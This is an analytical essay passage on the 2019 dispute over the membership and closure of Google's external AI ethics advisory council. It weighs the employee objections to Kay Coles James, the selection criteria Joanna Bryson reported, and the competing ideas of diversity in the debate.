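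Some of these gaps may have been deliberate. Google told Bryson that it had looked for people with expertise it lacked in-house, and its internal review team already included lawyers and human rights specialists. Because they worked for Google, the council would have had no independent lawyer to check their reading of the law.

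## The dispute over whom Google had chosen

Google published the members' biographies but did not explain why it had picked these eight people. In the PDF, Google promised "a diverse set of perspectives" without saying which differences it was looking for. Irina Raicu, one of the experts MIT Technology Review consulted after Google closed the council, thought the reaction might have been different if Google had given its reasons.

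The fullest account of the criteria comes from Bryson, who wrote that Google had told her it looked for four things:

1. Knowledge or skills that Google lacked in-house.
2. Diversity, by "sampling across broad spectrums".
3. A strong likelihood that the person would speak forcefully, clearly and critically, whatever the political implications.
4. Willingness to sit down and listen, to change position after learning something new, and to treat others with enough respect that everyone could be heard.

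Google employees Bryson knew added that the company "doesn't believe in binaries", so no member was there to represent a particular class of people. Bryson seems to have heard the criteria while asking Google about the closure, when the company had good reason to make its choices sound deliberate. But the emphasis on breadth predated the closure. According to the staff letter against James, which DevClass quoted, the person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as ensuring "diversity of thought".

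### From the announcement to the closure

People objected to James and Gibbens on Twitter on 26 March, the day of the announcement. On 30 March, Acquisti tweeted that he was declining to join. He said he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him. He would not tell reporters more, so it is a guess that he declined because of James.

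On Monday 1 April a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter asking Google to remove James. By 5:30 that afternoon, US Eastern time, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review. CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* reported that the organisers had claimed more than 900 employees by midday, though that figure may have included some outsiders. More than 1,600 employees had signed by the end of Tuesday. Common Dreams (2019) put the final count at nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders. The employees who signed made up about 2% of Google's workforce, but they numbered well over half as many as had signed the letter against Project Maven.

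On Wednesday Floridi wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice was "a grave error". He had recommended that Google remove James and hoped James would resign, according to the statement in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019). But Floridi stayed on the council. He thought it was a good idea and believed he could use his seat to "foster tolerance and mutual respect", as The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) reported. He would consider resigning later if he failed to make a difference.

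Google ended the council the next day, 4 April. It said that "in the current environment" the council "can't function as we wanted", without mentioning James, the letter or Acquisti. Bryson, who had expected Google either to defend its choice or to correct it, complained that the company had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", according to Business Insider. She wrote in May that Google had not even held a video call with the members as a group.

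Google later denied that the letter was the reason it disbanded the council. Questioned by Senator Ted Cruz at a hearing in July, Google vice president Karan Bhatia said that "a number of members" other than James had withdrawn and that the council was no longer viable, according to *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel* (del Guidice, 2019), an article in a news outlet with links to Heritage. Acquisti was the only member who had publicly withdrawn. Others may have done so privately, but Bryson and Floridi had both said they would stay. Cruz, a Republican, accused Google of giving in to its staff, so Bhatia had a reason to play down the letter.

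### The case for the eight

Bryson saw no need for every member to know about ethics, machine learning, law or policy, because the council was not meant as an ethics board. After the objections began, she spoke to the members she did not already know or to people who worked in their fields. She concluded that Google had assembled "exactly the advisory council they wanted".

Bryson (2019) discussed James in *What leaders are actually for*, a blog post from May. She wrote that nobody can rank all the candidates for a position, so critics can always name someone better by the measure they care about, and they may miss what the person chosen is good at. As an example, she wrote that James was the only member who had directly written technology policy for an American president, and said Google's announcement had pointed this out. But Google had described experience of public policy in general,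 and James's main job under President George W. Bush was running the government's personnel office.

Bryson also read the tweets by James that Google employees had emailed to her. She was "stunned by how not that extreme they were" compared with what other Republicans were saying. She did not know whether James believed everything in the tweets or followed the party line to keep influence within the party. Bryson found the critics' case persuasive "emotionally" and seriously reconsidered staying, but she thought a rule excluding James would exclude a large part of the country and make Google's decisions worse.

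The employees were objecting to what James's positions would do to people, and a common view can still be harmful. But Bryson's point does show that a standard that disqualified James for those tweets would have disqualified most leading Republicans too.

James defended herself in a Washington Post article a week after the council closed. She wrote that she had taken the invitation as a sign of fairness to conservatives, and had also wanted to test her thinking against members who might disagree. Those members, she said, had lost the chance to question her about any contradiction they saw between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family".

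James answered the charge of bigotry with her life story. In 1961, at age 12, she was one of about two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. The employees' hostility reminded her of that time. Her article does not discuss the tweets the employees objected to.

### The case against James and Gibbens

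The employees called James "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and linked to several of her tweets. In one she wrote that the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, was "anything but equality" and would open women's bathrooms and sports teams to "biological males". The day before, she had tweeted that powerful nations were pressing for "the radical redefining of sex". Critics also circulated a February tweet in which James supported President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the border. According to *Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (Sophie, 2019), an entry on the internet culture site Know Your Meme, she described thousands of "illegal aliens, dangerous criminals, drug smugglers and sex traffickers" crossing every day.

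One of the employees who drafted the letter told MIT Technology Review that James "denies trans people exist". In the tweets, James opposed both treating trans women as women in law and a bill that would have protected trans people from discrimination, but she did not deny that trans people exist.

These views were relevant to the council's work because some AI systems have misidentified transgender people, and facial recognition was to be the subject of the first meeting. James would have helped Google decide how much such errors mattered. The employees argued in the letter that the harms of AI "are not evenly distributed" and follow older patterns of discrimination. The drafter added that when AI fails, it fails for the groups that Heritage's policies already harm. Someone can oppose a civil rights bill and still want accurate products, so James might have objected to software that misread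 trans people's faces, but the employees had little reason to count on it.

Some of them also took the appointment personally. One complained on an internal message board about people who believed that some colleagues "either do not or should not exist", according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, said that staff had been asking Google to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI and that it had done the opposite (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*).

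Gibbens drew less criticism than James. A Vox article of 3 April, quoted on Kip Currier's blog, mentioned petitions against both women but gave a number of signatures only for the one against James. MIT Technology Review called Gibbens a contentious choice because her company worked for the defence industry and thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven. Google's principles allowed military work other than weapons, so choosing her did not contradict them, but it suggested that Google had not thought much about how the choice would look to the employees who had protested a year earlier.

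Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at Cal Poly, told MIT Technology Review that the council looked like a list of "some important people we know" and had only one philosopher. He said a council on AI law with only one lawyer would raise "serious red flags". He welcomed other specialists but wanted trained ethicists at the core.

Bryson only partly answers Lin by pointing out that this was not an ethics board. In the first sentence of the PDF, Google called its AI Principles "an ethical charter", and the council's job was to discuss hard questions under them. Most of those questions would have been partly ethical, whatever Google called the council. But a review of a facial recognition policy also needs people who know how the software fails and which customers would buy it, and a council made up mainly of philosophers could have missed both.

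### What the members knew about each other

Ellen Pao, founder of Project Include, which promotes diversity in technology companies, said it was "a huge mistake" for Google not to tell the whole group who they would be working with. If Pao meant that Google never told them, Bryson's account contradicts her, because Bryson said she received the names by email.

But Bryson wrote that the email "finally revealed" the names, which suggests she had agreed to serve some time before it came. Floridi also said he had not known in advance who the others would be. The two accounts are consistent if Google recruited the members one by one and sent the list afterwards. In that case Pao was right about the most important point, since the members could not consider who their colleagues would be before accepting. Pao also advised people to ask who else is in a group before they join it, but neither Bryson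 nor Floridi mentions having asked.

### Whether a seat is an endorsement

The employees wrote that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views", and explained that the appointment implied that hers was "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion". Google did imply that, because it had a very large number of people to choose from and publicly called itself "honored" to work with these eight. But it did not literally endorse her views. It chose people whom it expected to disagree, so it could not have endorsed all their views at once, and Walker had written that the members would speak only for themselves.

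On the day of the announcement, critics accused Bryson of making Google look good. She replied that this worried her too, but that what she knew was "more useful than my level of fame is validating", according to The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul*. If a member could improve Google's standing, as Bryson accepted, then a seat on the council could also improve James's.

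Giving James a seat could do some good as well as lend credibility, so Google was not necessarily wrong to include her. Floridi agreed with the employees that the invitation sent the wrong message, but thought he could do more good by arguing with James than by leaving. Sam Gregory of Witness suggested a firmer rule, that nobody with a record of being discriminatory or abusive should sit on such a group. This rule has the advantage of not depending on how many people sign a letter, but somebody would have to decide whether opposing the Equality Act counts as such a record. The two sides mostly disagreed about that question.

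### Two meanings of diversity

Google's defenders and critics both wanted diversity but disagreed about what it meant. The employee who appointed James meant a range of opinion. The letter called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity" and urged Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making".

Jake Metcalf of Data & Society made a similar argument. He said that automated decisions were likely to do the worst harm to politically marginal groups whom the software sorts into categories, and that Google had put "viewpoint diversity" ahead of their interests. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, wanted Google to seek out "experts on their own lived experiences". She proposed paying communities to review products during development, which Google could have done without changing the council's membership.

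Bryson's view was closer to the critics' than it may seem. She wanted members with "as different of lived experiences" as possible, and in May she wrote that leaders should represent as many affected people as they can. She guessed that Google had chosen three Americans to cover business, government and lobbying, three academics with European passports because Europe was doing the best job of regulation, and one person each from the Far East and the global South. Her guess would explain the list fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with her contacts at Google telling her that nobody was there to represent a class. Bryson herself called James a "very carefully selected representative" of much of the country.

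James could speak from experience about racial discrimination, a serious problem in AI. But she could not speak for trans people or recent immigrants, the groups the employees were most worried about, and none of the eight biographies mentions work with either. With eight seats, Google could have included both a conservative and someone from one of those groups. Its critics would probably still have objected to James, but would have had a weaker case that Google had ignored the people most at risk.

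### Whether Google wanted political balance

The best evidence that Google had Republicans in mind is another part of Bryson's reply on 26 March. She wrote that she had pushed Google before "on some of their associations", and that it said it needed diversity to be "convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP". She was reporting conversations with the company, and she wrote before the staff letter existed. But she did not say who had told her this, and the GOP may have been her own example. The conversation may also have been about Google's other connections, since Bryson had been slow to look up who else was on the council. The tweet makes it likely that Google wanted to persuade Republicans, but it doesn't show that Google chose James for that reason.

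Pichai's meeting with Trump is much weaker evidence. They met on 27 March, the day after the announcement, so the meeting cannot have led to the invitations, although preparations for it could have affected the timing or the choice of names. Trump tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness", which shows that complaints of bias against conservatives were under discussion that week, but he did not mention the council. Google had courted conservatives before, as a major sponsor of the 2018 CPAC conference, according to The Verge. This makes a political motive more plausible but does not connect it to James.

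Some Google employees assumed the company had such a motive and approved of it. They argued on internal message boards that the council was probably "a political creation" and so needed a conservative, while others called the appointment pandering. James also thought the seat had political value to Google. In her article, she asked how the company could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left".

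O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that Bryson, who described herself as a liberal, thought political diversity made sense and did not believe the council was just for show. The case for political diversity is reasonable, since Google's products affect people of every political persuasion and a policy on facial recognition would last longer if both parties found it fair. But a council that Google chose partly to win over politicians would have had less time and fewer seats for the people the software might harm.

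Google could also have looked for a different conservative, perhaps one who had worked on privacy or surveillance. Bryson wrote in May that everyone in power in the Republican Party was just quoting the party line. If so, another leading Republican would probably have offered much the same opinions. A conservative law professor or a retired judge would have been freer to disagree with the party.
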